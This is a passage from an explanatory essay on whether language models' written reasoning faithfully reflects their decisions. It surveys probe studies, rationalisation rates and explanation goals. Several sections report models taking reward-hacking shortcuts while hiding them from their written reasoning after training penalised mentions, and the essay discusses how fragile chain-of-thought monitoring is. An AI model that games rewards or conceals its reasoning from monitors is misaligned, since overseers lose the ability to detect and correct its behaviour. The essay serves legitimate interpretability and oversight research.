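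Other tests change the chain of thought itself. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers have cut it short, paraphrased it and inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't depend on the text. The results vary with the model and the task. One earlier study found that models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only one type of hint.

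Tests with planted hints may also be unlike normal use, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X, with a plausible argument each time. Rates of such rationalisation ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The Claude result is compatible with Anthropic's much worse figure for the same model, because this test only catches unfaithful reasoning that leads to inconsistent answers, and a model that relies on a hidden hint may still answer consistently.

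*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between a model's thinking text and its final answer. A user who sees only the answer may miss a reason given in the thinking text.

### Looking for the decision before the text

Researchers can also apply probes to language models. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) detects a reasoning model's decision to use a tool in the model's activations before the decision appears in the text. If the language-model robot had chosen the hall before writing anything, its comparison of 6 and 9 minutes might be a rationalisation. However, an early decision may be only a first inclination that the reasoning could still reverse. To find out, researchers would have to change the reasoning and check whether the decision changes.

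For longer plans, the text the model writes seems to matter more. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the moves of GPT-OSS-20B in a navigation task with four possible moves. The best probe predicted the next move with 66.49% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. For the next five moves together, the best result was 7.3%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but too low to provide a usable plan. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) likewise finds that activations mainly support the next steps of reasoning rather than the whole course of it. If the model has no complete plan before it starts writing, it probably relies on the text to build one.

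The evidence for this is indirect, because a weak probe result doesn't prove that the model has no plan. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) warns that its methods may fail to decode a plan that exists, and that a complex probe may infer a plan that the model doesn't have. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore combines simple probes with activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another run to see whether the output changes. As in Sokoban, patching can show that the model uses the information the probes find.

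### When training changes what the model writes

Even if a chain of thought reveals a model's reasons, further training can make it less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

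Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to words associated with shortcuts. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would then have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would therefore have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

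In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents at Anthropic similar to Google's. Redwood Research warns that later models could partly inherit the problem if developers use the affected models' reasoning as a starting point for training. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't depend much on reading chains of thought.

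A change in a model's design could have a similar effect. *anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a news report that OpenAI uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next piece of text. According to the report, this has not caused problems in practice with OpenAI's Astra model. But the Sokoban network also repeats its layers, and it plans without writing anything down. A language model that can work out more in this way needs to put less of its reasoning in its text.

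Reading chains of thought has still been effective for detecting misbehaviour, according to *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues). For this purpose, the text only has to reveal a problem, not fully explain the decision. But the paper also warns that this effectiveness may not survive changes in training, which fits Google's result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity".

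### One text and three questions

The three aims arguably merge in the language-model robot. Its sentence about the hall and the corridor compares the plan with the user's foil, as an XAIP explanation would. A learned policy produced both the sentence and the action that followed, so XRL has to explain both. If the robot keeps the text, it has a record of the options it considered, much like the episodic memory that Langley and colleagues wanted. One answer could serve a user who asks any of the three communities' questions. The methods also overlap, since researchers use probes and interventions to look for plans in both game-playing networks and language models.

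However, the same sentence can succeed as one kind of explanation and fail as another:

| Situation | Does it justify the route? | Does it report why the robot chose it? | Does it predict later choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison decided the choice, but the hall now takes 12 minutes | No | Yes | Yes, while the robot's times stay the same |
| The times are right, but the robot really goes by the clock | Yes | No | Only while badges and mornings coincide |
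| The comparison decided the choice today, but the robot reasons differently when the user words the request differently | Yes | Yes | No |

Each failure needs a different check. Someone has to compare the times with the building to test the justification. Researchers can test the history by changing the text or the activations and seeing whether the robot still takes the hall. They have to run the robot in many situations to test the prediction. A perfect score on one check is little evidence of how the robot's explanation would do on the others, which strengthens the case for keeping the questions apart. But explainers can now draw on the same material, and a method from one community can help to answer another's question.

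Developers can also design agents so that more of the text they write is certain to affect what they do. In *Schema* (2026), a language-model agent writes a program that predicts what each action will do in its environment. The system checks the program against past observations and searches it for a plan. The agent carries out the plan one action at a time, and stops to revise the program if a prediction fails. *Schema* is about exploring unknown environments, but its agents also produce much of what the three communities need for explanations. If the hospital robot worked this way, an explainer could add the corridor as a constraint and search the program for a rival plan, as in model restriction. A failed prediction would also provide a record of why the robot changed its plan.

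The program would have produced the route, unlike a chain of thought that the robot might ignore. But the language model also chooses the target, the search method and how long to search, so a full history of the decision would have to include those choices too.
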